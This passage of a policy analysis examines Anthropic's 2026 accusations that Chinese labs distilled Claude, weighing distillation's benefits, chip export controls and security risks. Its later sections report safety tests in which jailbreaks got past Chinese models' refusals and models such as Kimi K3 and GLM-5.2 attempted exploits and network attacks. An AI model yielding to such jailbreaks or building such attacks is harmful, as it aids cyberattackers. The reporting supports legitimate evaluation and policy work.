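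The smallest student beat both American models at mathematics, but on the science questions it scored 33.8%, not far above the 25% it would get by guessing, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65%. Relatively few examples can evidently teach a small model to work through a problem step by step, but they don't give it the knowledge of a much larger model.

This was close to a best case for distillation. DeepSeek owned the teacher, so it had R1's complete reasoning and could run the model as many times as it wanted to pay for. Anyone copying Claude has to find a way to elicit its reasoning, and Lambert thinks the data would be very hard to train on without that reasoning. DeepSeek described ordinary fine-tuning on the text of the samples, so Epoch AI seems to be mistaken when it suggests in a footnote that DeepSeek also used R1's word probabilities. If DeepSeek had used them, the result would be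 a poor guide to what a lab could do with Claude.

DeepSeek also compared imitation directly with reinforcement learning. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without R1's samples. That version scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the one trained on R1's samples. The gap on GPQA was smaller, 55.0% to 62.1%. For a model of that size, imitating a strong model worked better than a long run of reinforcement learning and was cheaper.

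DeepSeek's own large model learned to reason mostly through practice. DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero from V3's pretrained base by reinforcement learning alone, with no reasoning examples to imitate. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, within nine points of the finished R1's score. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek made changes for R1, including starting its training with a small set of examples. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, uses the R1-Zero result to argue that copied reasoning is useful at the start of training but not essential.

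R1-Zero is the better guide to the three companies' main models, which have far more than 32 billion parameters. It is still an imperfect test, because by 2024 the web contained a lot of text written by American models, and some of it had probably ended up in V3's pretraining data. For the same reason, the Zyphra researcher doubts that Microsoft managed to remove every AI-written reasoning trace from the training data of a recent model.

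### Estimates since R1

In April 2026, an Epoch AI author estimated that distillation gives a "several-fold" saving in computing power, but called this a weak guess. The estimate combines evidence about training tokens and model size, which are different savings, and neither converts neatly into computing power. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens, but its developers also used other methods, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

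If the saving were threefold, a lab with a tenth of a rival's computing power could perform as if it had about a third. That would help a lot but still leave the lab well behind. A tenfold gap is realistic, since by Epoch AI's figures Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

The average also hides that distillation helps most with skills a lab has not yet learned to train for. Lambert wrote in February that copying the leader in such an area can produce "massive performance boosts". At the time, he thought no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 at long tasks with tools. Moonshot and MiniMax were collecting examples of these skills, which is the best reason to take Anthropic's claim seriously. Lambert expected the advantage to fade within months as other models caught up, giving labs plenty of alternatives to copy. More recently,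 he has said that a first batch of copied answers could also be very useful for CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which the American labs are far ahead.

But a better model is not always a better teacher. A student model sometimes gets worse after training on a particular teacher's answers, for reasons that are hard to predict. The 2025 paper on OpenThoughts, an open set of reasoning examples, found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B taught better than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on benchmarks. Lambert says that developers of open models have found it very hard to update their methods to use the strongest teachers. A lab with millions of Claude's answers therefore still has a research problem to solve before it gets much out of them.

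### How much of Chinese progress is copying?

American officials have made stronger claims than Anthropic. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without Western supply, by which it meant stolen model capabilities, imported chipmaking equipment, imported memory chips and rented access to restricted processors. Nearly anyone would agree that losing all four would be crippling, but the claim doesn't show how much distillation contributes.

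The committee was more specific in November, when it and the House Committee on Homeland Security published the results of the inquiry that had begun with their letter to Anysphere. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced, in the wording printed by the House Homeland Security Committee, that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The last six words also appear in Anthropic's February sentence, so the committees may well have taken the idea from Anthropic. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, which can explain why they chose Chinese models but would not know what went into training them. The committees also consulted American AI developers and received classified briefings. These are likelier sources for the finding, but outsiders can't check them.

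Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was more careful in a memo that April. He wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The word "appear" matters because Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind and worse in general, and Lambert thinks Chinese labs' approach to benchmarks makes them look a bit closer to the Americans than they are. Distillation could therefore explain much of the apparent progress that Anthropic was writing about, but rather less of the real progress.

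Researchers who study Chinese AI generally give distillation a smaller role. Toner told the Senate that public information does not show how significant it is. She thought it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers can follow the Americans so quickly, and that several other factors were at least as important. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House Select Committee that the campaigns were serious but "do not fully explain" the progress. He said the labs stay close behind for several reasons, including distillation, more efficient models, smuggled chips and computing power abroad (Chan, 2026).

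Chan's examples of Chinese engineering are useful because a lab could hardly have copied them from Claude's answers, which can include code or the solution to a physics problem but don't reveal how Anthropic built Claude. DeepSeek designed a version of attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate the words in a text to each other, that needs less computing power, and Z.ai has since adopted it. Moonshot developed another version that can handle a million tokens at once with much less memory. It also built Kimi K2 Thinking to run on very low-precision numbers, which makes it cheaper to operate. These inventions mostly save money and computing power, though, so Moonshot could still have taught its efficient model to use tools by copying Claude.

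The same uncertainty applies to Kimi K3, which US officials accused Moonshot of copying from Claude. Some of the experts Shen quoted in July pointed to its technical innovations. Lambert argued that distillation from Claude Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, because Fable 5 came out too late. Earlier Claude models could still have helped.

Part of this disagreement is about what "depend" means. Distillation might have contributed a lot to a model that its developer could have built without it, at greater cost. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* mainly argues that the labs could manage without American models. American labs pay companies such as Scale and Mercor to have human experts solve problems and write down their reasoning, and China has plenty of experts who could do the same. On this view, Chinese labs copy models because it is far cheaper than managing people, and the author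 says that Zyphra does so too. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts "a temporary setback" if the labs could no longer distill, and expects independent labs to suffer more than the big technology companies. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are all independent labs, so Anthropic's claim may be truer of them than of Chinese AI in general. But Alibaba was the heaviest user of Claude in Anthropic's later figures, which suggests that big companies find distillation worthwhile too.

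Lambert and the Zyphra researcher also argue that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows, because a model has to learn from its own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. They are probably right about the trend, but the argument leaves out some of what Anthropic reported. The Zyphra researcher names varied and robust training tasks as one of the real bottlenecks in reinforcement learning, and Lambert says getting the prompts is often the hardest part of preparing data. If the labs had Claude write tasks in bulk, it was helping with that bottleneck too. The labs could have used other models for this, including their own, so losing Claude would slow them down rather than stop them.

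The LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a home-grown part and a part derived from the United States. It puts distillation in the second part, along with smuggled chips, espionage and the help Chinese engineers get from using American models at work. It calls distillation's influence "plausibly significant", and the public evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

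### Measuring it

Benchmark scores can't settle the question because, as the Washington think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) warns, they can't separate home-grown progress from the gains of distillation. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* compares the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The US agencies dated the copying from "at least late 2024". Most of the period in which the gap narrowed therefore came before the earliest date they gave, and the gap widened during a year in which they say the copying was under way. But earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have widened further without the later copying.

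Tracing a model's style does not measure the benefit either. Some researchers use a method called "slop forensics", which compares the words and phrases a model uses unusually often with those of other models. According to Epoch AI, the results could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. A similar style may show where some of a model's training text came from, but a model could pick up Claude's characteristic phrases without getting any better at programming.

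A lab could settle the question by training the same base model twice, with the same computing power and reinforcement learning, but leaving Claude's outputs out of one version. Testing both versions on new problems would show how much the outputs contributed. To find out whether it depended on them, the lab would have to replace them with the best substitute it could get, such as answers from its own models or from paid experts. DeepSeek's comparison using the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was a small experiment of this kind, but the teacher was R1 and the student was not one of DeepSeek's main models.

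DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are best placed to run the full version, but they have little reason to publish a result that proves Anthropic right. Anthropic could run part of it, because it has the exchanges, and both DeepSeek and Moonshot have released base models that anyone can download and train. Anthropic could fine-tune one of these on the exchanges it attributed to that company and report how much the model improved at the skills the prompts were meant to extract. It would not know which exchanges the lab had kept, or how much of the gain would remain after the lab's own reinforcement learning, but it would have a number to support "in significant part", which the February post did not include. Anthropic also did not say in the post how good MiniMax's new model was at agentic coding, although it had watched that campaign from data collection to the model's release.

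## Does distillation strengthen or weaken the case for chip export controls?

Distillation makes chip export controls less effective, because a Chinese lab that copies Claude needs fewer chips to reach a given level of capability. The controls still matter, since the labs need far more computing power for the rest of their work than for copying. Anthropic claimed that copying at scale itself requires advanced chips, and this is the weakest part of its argument. A lab can collect Claude's answers with almost no computing power of its own, then train a model to imitate them in about a day on a few dozen chips.

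### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic made its case in two short paragraphs of the February post. It comes down to five steps:

1. Export controls help to keep American AI ahead of Chinese AI.
2. Distillation lets Chinese labs close the gap by another route.
3. People who can't see the copying take the labs' rapid progress as proof that clever engineering has beaten the controls.
4. Copying on a large scale itself requires advanced chips.
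5. The government should therefore keep the controls and enforce them, because a lab with fewer chips can do less training and less copying.

Anthropic did not mention enforcement in those paragraphs, but the last step depends on it, because an unenforced ban would limit neither training nor copying.

The distillation campaigns gave Anthropic a new reason to support export controls, which it had favored long before it published this evidence. In January 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the controls "the most important determinant" of whether the world would be unipolar or bipolar, according to TechInformed. He meant whether only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful AI, or China would have it too.

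### The week of 23 February

Anthropic published the post during a dispute over the H200, then Nvidia's second most advanced chip. President Trump had decided in December 2025 to let Chinese companies buy it, and the Commerce Department issued the rule in mid-January. The rule required an American laboratory to test the chips first, and Nvidia could send China no more than half as many as it sold in the United States, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

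Members of both parties objected. Within a week of the rule's publication, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to keep the more advanced Blackwell chips out of China for two years (Crosley, 2026, *The H200 Paradox*). On 29 January, John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical support, and that the Chinese army had since built DeepSeek's models into its systems. He wanted the department to enforce the H200 rule strictly, even if that ended the exports (House Select Committee on China, 2026, *Moolenaar*).

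On the day of Anthropic's post, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, which the controls ban from China. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) said the official believed the chips were in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarised an earlier report by The Information that described one possible route. Smugglers installed the chips in data centres in countries where Nvidia could legally sell them, waited for the server makers to inspect them, and then dismantled them and shipped them to China.

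The official also told Reuters that DeepSeek's new model had probably relied on distillation from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The public therefore heard on the same day that DeepSeek was copying American models and training on smuggled American chips.

The next day, a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee held a hearing on enforcing export controls. Its chair, Bill Huizenga, cited the previous night's Reuters story in his opening remarks (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had seen conflicting sales figures for H200 chips and asked how many had gone to China. David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, said his understanding was that none had so far. House committees normally give a week's notice of hearings, so Anthropic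 could have known about this one when it chose its publication date, but there is no public evidence that it chose the date for that reason.

### Are the controls protecting an American lead?

Chinese companies' efforts to get banned chips are good evidence that the controls deprive them of something they need. Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, told Reuters that DeepSeek's reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed a "massive shortfall" of Chinese-made chips. DeepSeek would have little reason to smuggle hardware if it could get everything it wanted by questioning Claude. It is harder to show how much of the American lead comes from the controls, because American companies also have more money and started earlier.

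Some people think the controls will shrink the lead in the long run. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that selling advanced chips to China gives Chinese rivals such as Huawei less incentive to catch up. Their argument depends on China buying the chips and no longer trying to replace them, but when the United States allowed H200 sales, Beijing refused most of the deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says Beijing did so to build demand for Chinese chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Sacks and Huang could reply that Beijing learned from years of American controls not to depend on American suppliers, but even if they are right, selling the chips now would not undo that.

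Anthropic gave no figure in February for how much distillation had narrowed the American lead. In July its head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, told the Aspen Security Forum that the lead was six to nine months and that he thought it could have been "a year to 18 months" without distillation, according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. On those figures, copying has cut the lead by about half. The current lead can be roughly measured by how long Chinese models take to match American ones, but the lead without distillation is a guess, and the previous section gave reasons to think copying has narrowed the lead by less than that. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, expects that an end to distillation attacks would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

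Anthropic has a stronger case when it warns against reading Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed. DeepSeek's R1 led many people in Washington to worry that China could catch up despite the restrictions. That worry was reasonable, but no one could conclude from R1 alone that engineering had made the chips unnecessary. A Chinese model might be good because of engineering, copying, chips bought before a ban, or smuggling, and each would call for a different policy. If smuggled Blackwells helped, for instance, the problem is enforcement.

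This answers only one argument against the controls, though. If someone doubts that the controls work, the existence of copying gives them no reason to think otherwise.

### Buying capability through a chat interface

Export controls work by making computing power scarce in China. Anthropic uses a lot of computing power to train Claude, and anyone who can send Claude a prompt gets some of the benefit. If a Chinese lab can get much of that benefit by buying Claude's answers and training its own model on them, a shortage of chips is less of an obstacle.

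A lab doesn't need advanced chips to collect Claude's answers, because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic owns or rents. The lab needs only ordinary machines to send prompts and save the answers. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, MiniMax's whole collection would be 26 billion tokens, or about 100 gigabytes of text, which would fit on a laptop.

Anthropic's evidence strengthens this objection. All the copying Anthropic reported took place while the chip controls were in force, so the more of China's progress it attributes to copying, the less the controls can have held China back. By Chhabra's figures, Chinese labs made up half of the lead despite the controls. A shortage of chips may even encourage copying, since a method that saves computing power is most useful to labs that have little.

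### What imitation costs

Anthropic could answer that the lab still has to train a model on the text, and that this takes chips. It does, but surprisingly few. Engineers estimate the computing cost of training with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Only the parameters used for that token count, and in many recent models these are a small fraction of the total.

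MiniMax's M2, which the US agencies accused it of improving with Claude's answers, has about 10 billion active parameters. Training a model of that size once on 26 billion tokens takes

6 × (10 × 10⁹) × (26 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10²¹ operations.

The Nvidia H100, the H200's predecessor, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, which is realistic for training, a single H100 would need about 1,100 hours, or six and a half weeks.

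In practice, a lab would use more than one chip, if only because M2 is too big for one. It has about 230 billion parameters in total, and a common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory for each, or 3.7 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes. Sixty-four of them would have enough memory and could finish the job in about 17 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek has used to estimate the cost of its own training runs, MiniMax would pay about $2,200.

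Buying Claude's answers would cost more than training on them. Anthropic's list price for its Opus models in early 2026 was $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so 26 billion tokens would cost between $130,000 and $650,000. Even if a reseller charged a tenth of that, the answers would cost about six times as much as training on them once.

The true figure for training could be considerably higher. At 25,000 tokens per exchange, the highest assumption in the previous section, a single pass would take 13,700 chip-hours. A lab might also train on the data several times and train a few trial versions before the final one. Even ten times that many chip-hours would occupy 1,000 H100s for less than six days. Anthropic's claim that extraction "at scale requires access to advanced chips" is therefore true only in the sense that a lab needs some. The controls would have to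 be nearly airtight to prevent a training run of this size, and Chinese companies could do it on Chinese chips or on older Nvidia chips they bought legally.

### What the labs still need chips for

The better reply to the objection is that imitation is a small part of what an AI company does. The table compares it with three larger jobs. DeepSeek reported the figures for its own models, which it trained on H800s. Nvidia made the H800 for China as a version of the H100, and the United States banned its sale there in 2023. The H800 has slower connections between chips but does arithmetic at the same speed, so an hour on one chip is roughly comparable to an hour on the other.

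| Job | Active parameters | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating MiniMax's exchanges (2,000 tokens each) | 10 billion | 1,100 |
| Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 37 billion | 101,000 |
| Pretraining DeepSeek's V3 | 37 billion | 2.66 million |
| Serving a trillion tokens a day for a year | 10 billion | About 20 million |

Reinforcement learning takes more computing power than imitation because the model has to produce its own attempts before it can learn from them. Suppose a lab has Claude write 50,000 tasks, in line with the "tens of thousands" that Anthropic mentioned. If the lab's model makes sixteen attempts at each, and an attempt takes 30,000 tokens, it generates 24 billion tokens in one pass through the tasks. That is nearly as much text as the whole MiniMax collection, and labs make many passes. Generating text also often leaves much of a chip's computing power unused,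 because fetching the model's active parameters from memory for each new token takes longer than the arithmetic.

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 90 times as many chip-hours as the imitation example. R1-Zero has nearly four times as many active parameters, which explains part of the difference, but a factor of about 25 remains. So a lab that has Claude write its training tasks needs more chips to benefit from them. Anthropic's claim about chips is much more plausible if "extraction" includes this later training, but Anthropic didn't say that it does.

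Pretraining takes even more computing power because it uses so much text. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 570 times as many tokens as in the imitation example, and Claude's answers cannot replace most of them. A lab can skip pretraining by starting from someone else's open-weight model, as Anysphere did with Kimi K2.5, so one Chinese company with enough chips can do the pretraining for many others. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 chips in less than two months, so controls that let a few thousand chips through will not prevent a model of that class. The leading models now take much more computing power, which gives the controls a better chance of making a difference.

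Serving customers may need the most chips of all. A model does about two operations per active parameter for each token it handles. Assuming a trillion tokens a day, which is plausible for a popular product, a model with 10 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10²² operations daily. If the chips run at 10% of their top speed because of the memory problem, the company needs around 2,300 H100s running around the clock. In half an hour, those chips would use as many chip-hours as the whole imitation run. Copied answers can help a company build a smaller model that is cheaper to run, but running it still takes chips. A Chinese company with too few chips may therefore have an excellent model and still struggle to offer it to many customers or to run large numbers of agents for its own research.

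So distillation makes each chip more useful but doesn't replace it. Suppose it triples what a lab gets from its computing power, which is within the "several-fold" range that the Epoch AI author guessed. A lab with 10,000 chips then does as well as it would with 30,000 without distillation. If the controls cut its supply to 5,000, it does as well as it would with 15,000, so losing half its chips still halves its effective computing power.

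This arithmetic is too simple near the frontier, because a student model gains less from its teacher as it catches up. To overtake Claude, a lab would have to find improvements that Claude's answers don't contain, which would take a lot of computing power. Chip controls are therefore better at stopping Chinese labs from taking the lead than at stopping them from following a few months behind.

### Did the shortage of chips limit the copying?

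Anthropic wrote that restricting chips limits "the scale of illicit distillation". Its later figures show little sign of this effect. It attributed about nine times as many exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone as to all three campaigns it described in February combined. China was legally receiving hardly any new American chips in those months. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

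Alibaba could also have used older chips, smuggled ones or ones rented abroad, and it might have copied even more if it had been able to buy chips freely. But a ninefold increase during a shortage suggests that chips were not the main limit on how much the labs collected. Access to Claude is a more likely limit. Chhabra said in July that Anthropic was closing accounts that helped with distillation "on the order of millions of accounts per week", compared with the 24,000 accounts in the February post.

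Anthropic could have made a better argument from distillation to chip controls. Fedasiuk points out that nobody can fully enforce a ban on distillation, since any customer, including a legitimate one, can turn a model's answers into training data. If American companies can't stop the copying, the government has more reason to restrict the computing power that the copiers need next, for reinforcement learning and for serving customers. This argument works even if imitation takes little computing power, but it depends on the government being able to keep the chips away from the labs, and the Reuters report was a reason to doubt that.

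### Chip policy in December 2026

The United States still considers H200 sales to China case by case, as it did in February, but Nvidia has stopped selling the chips there. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, went ahead in August under Chinese import licences. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's family in its third quarter. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company's forecasts no longer included these sales, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

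The Commerce Department has also restricted the remote renting of chips, which its rules allowed in February. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for American companies' operations there. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the details in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The department is taking comments until 19 January and could still change the rule.

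The rule has little effect on imitation because it sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a data centre can provide Chinese customers with roughly 760 of them before the rule applies. With that many chips, a lab could finish the MiniMax example in an hour and a half. It could match R1-Zero's reinforcement learning in less than six days, but pretraining V3 would take nearly five months. A lab could also rent from several data centres that aren't linked, which would suit reinforcement learning better than pretraining because separate sites can work on separate attempts.

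Enforcement remains a problem. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Technopolis News wrote in November that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips. An export lawyer it cited thought the training may have happened in data centres outside China, which the new rule would cover if they are large enough.

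Congress may soon write some of the restrictions into law. On the day of Huang's testimony, the committee's chair, Tim Scott, agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). They would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, require companies to track advanced chips after export, and restrict sales of the machines that make them. They would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, possibly including the H200. Congressional leaders had not released the final text by 4 December, so the ban on Blackwell sales to China still depends on Commerce Department rules, which the administration can change without a vote.

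## Why did Anthropic call distillation a national security risk?

Anthropic gave three reasons in the February post. Copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Chinese labs can pass the copied abilities on to China's military, intelligence and surveillance bodies. And if the labs release copied models as open-weight models, those abilities spread beyond any government's control. These dangers are real, but capable Chinese models would pose them even if nobody had copied Claude. The main added risk from distillation is that Chinese labs may get dangerous abilities months earlier, which would leave everyone else less time to prepare.

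### Why a copied model may not refuse

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse dangerous requests, and it also runs separate filter programs that check prompts and answers and can block them. The filters run on Anthropic's side of the connection, so a lab can't copy them by collecting Claude's answers.

A lab could train a student model to copy Claude's refusals, but the student learns only from the examples it gets, and hardly any of those would be refusals. The three labs mostly asked for help with coding, reasoning and tool use, and Claude has little reason to refuse a request to fix a bug. A lab would also probably throw away any refusals it did collect, because they don't teach the skill it wants.

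Anthropic first wrote that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", then more cautiously that they are "unlikely to retain" them. The second claim is the defensible one, because a lab can add its own safety training after copying a model.

The argument is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, although Anthropic mentioned them together. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it, so training on Claude's ordinary coding answers could make a model better at hacking even if Claude refused every request for an attack. Help with a biological weapon depends more on specialist knowledge, which a model gets mainly from pretraining. If Claude refuses the dangerous questions, its answers won't contain that knowledge. Anthropic did not list biology among the subjects that any of the three labs asked about.

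### Tests of Chinese models

Anthropic cited no safety tests in the February post, though some existed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. The testers sent openly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Earlier that year, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 common jailbreaks on DeepSeek's R1, which blocked none of them, Fortune (2025) reported.

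CAISI probably didn't test the American and Chinese models under quite the same conditions. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* describes the testers running the models' weights themselves instead of using the companies' services, which was possible with DeepSeek's models but not with GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, whose weights are secret. The American results may therefore reflect the companies' filters as well as the models' own refusals. The comparison is a fair measure of what a criminal could get from each model, but a weaker measure of how carefully DeepSeek trained its models.

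CAISI described its methods in more detail when it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu (Z.ai) released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. They sent each request on its own, then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

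The testers then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The flaws are in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, each of which could run to 300 messages. It had evidently learned to refuse people who say they mean harm, but not to refuse the same kind of work when nobody mentions a victim. Any developer would find it hard to decide when a model should refuse such work, because security professionals also build exploits to find out how serious a flaw is.

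GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI measured how often the models answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show how much the models would help someone build a weapon.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 did no better on cyberattacks. In July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack a simulated company network. But it was much worse at both than the best American models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any code they like on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the strongest American models averaged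 20. The network attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the American models, and finished the attack in one of its ten attempts. (The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder.)

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the gap. Claude's safeguards could, for example, keep most exploit work out of the answers a lab can collect, leaving the copied model good at programming but weaker at cyberattacks. If so, Claude's refusals offer some protection even against a lab that copies Claude.

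The newest results are for GLM-5.3, which Zhipu announced in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic was testing a competitor, so an outside check would be useful, but the result fits what CAISI found when it asked the previous version to build exploits.

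None of these results is for a model by MiniMax, which ran the largest of the three campaigns.

### Is distillation to blame for the weak safeguards?

The tests aren't enough to determine this, because nobody compared these models with versions trained without copied answers. The labs' own choices are probably the larger cause.

American companies that distil their own models can keep safeguards by training the smaller model to refuse harmful requests afterwards. A Chinese lab that copies Claude can do the same. Zhipu, which both Anthropic and the US agencies accuse of distillation, seems to have made some effort, since GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests.

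Zhipu also held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's security, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu said its protections included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen. Anthropic's results suggest these protections did not work very well, but adding safeguards badly is a different problem from losing them through copying.

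Distillation may make the problem somewhat worse. Fine-tuning a model can weaken refusals it has learned, even when the new examples are harmless, so a lab that adds Claude's coding answers late in training may need to repeat its safety training. Distillation could also let a lab build a dangerously capable model before it has enough people working on safety.

### DeepSeek's political answers

Anthropic's most memorable example in February, DeepSeek's use of Claude to write "censorship-safe" versions of political questions, was about a different kind of restriction.

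If Anthropic read the prompts correctly, the example shows that distillation can add restrictions to a model. DeepSeek decided how it wanted its models to behave and had Claude write the examples. It could have collected Claude's refusals to help with cyberattacks the same way, but Anthropic did not report that DeepSeek did so. This supports the view that a model's safeguards depend mostly on what the lab wants.

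Other Chinese labs restrict political answers carefully too. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in several languages and found that its answers matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Moonshot may well have trained the model to be stricter for the audience that Chinese regulators care about most, although some of the difference could come from the Chinese text in its training data. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models did.

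The example is much weaker evidence of a plot by the Chinese state. China requires public AI services to follow its rules on political content, so any company that wants to offer a chatbot there needs answers like these. DeepSeek would have had a commercial reason to collect them even if no official asked it to. Anthropic also did not say how many of DeepSeek's exchanges were about politics. Claude apparently wrote the answers when asked, so its safeguards did not flag the requests as harmful.

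### Military and intelligence use

Anthropic warned that foreign labs could feed what they copied into "military, intelligence, and surveillance systems". It named offensive cyber operations, disinformation and mass surveillance as possible uses. The post gave no example of anything copied from Claude being used this way.

There is some evidence that the Chinese military uses Chinese commercial models. The main source is a January letter from the chair of the House Select Committee on China, who wrote that the army was using DeepSeek's models. He also repeated a finding from the committee's 2025 report that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure tied to a company the United States has designated a Chinese military company. But he wrote the letter before Anthropic published its accusations, and DeepSeek, the lab whose models have the best-documented military use, seems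 to have gained the least from Claude by then.

Zhipu has attracted similar suspicion. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025, saying it was helping to modernise China's military. The November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee has an annex on Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force, the Chinese army's cyber branch.

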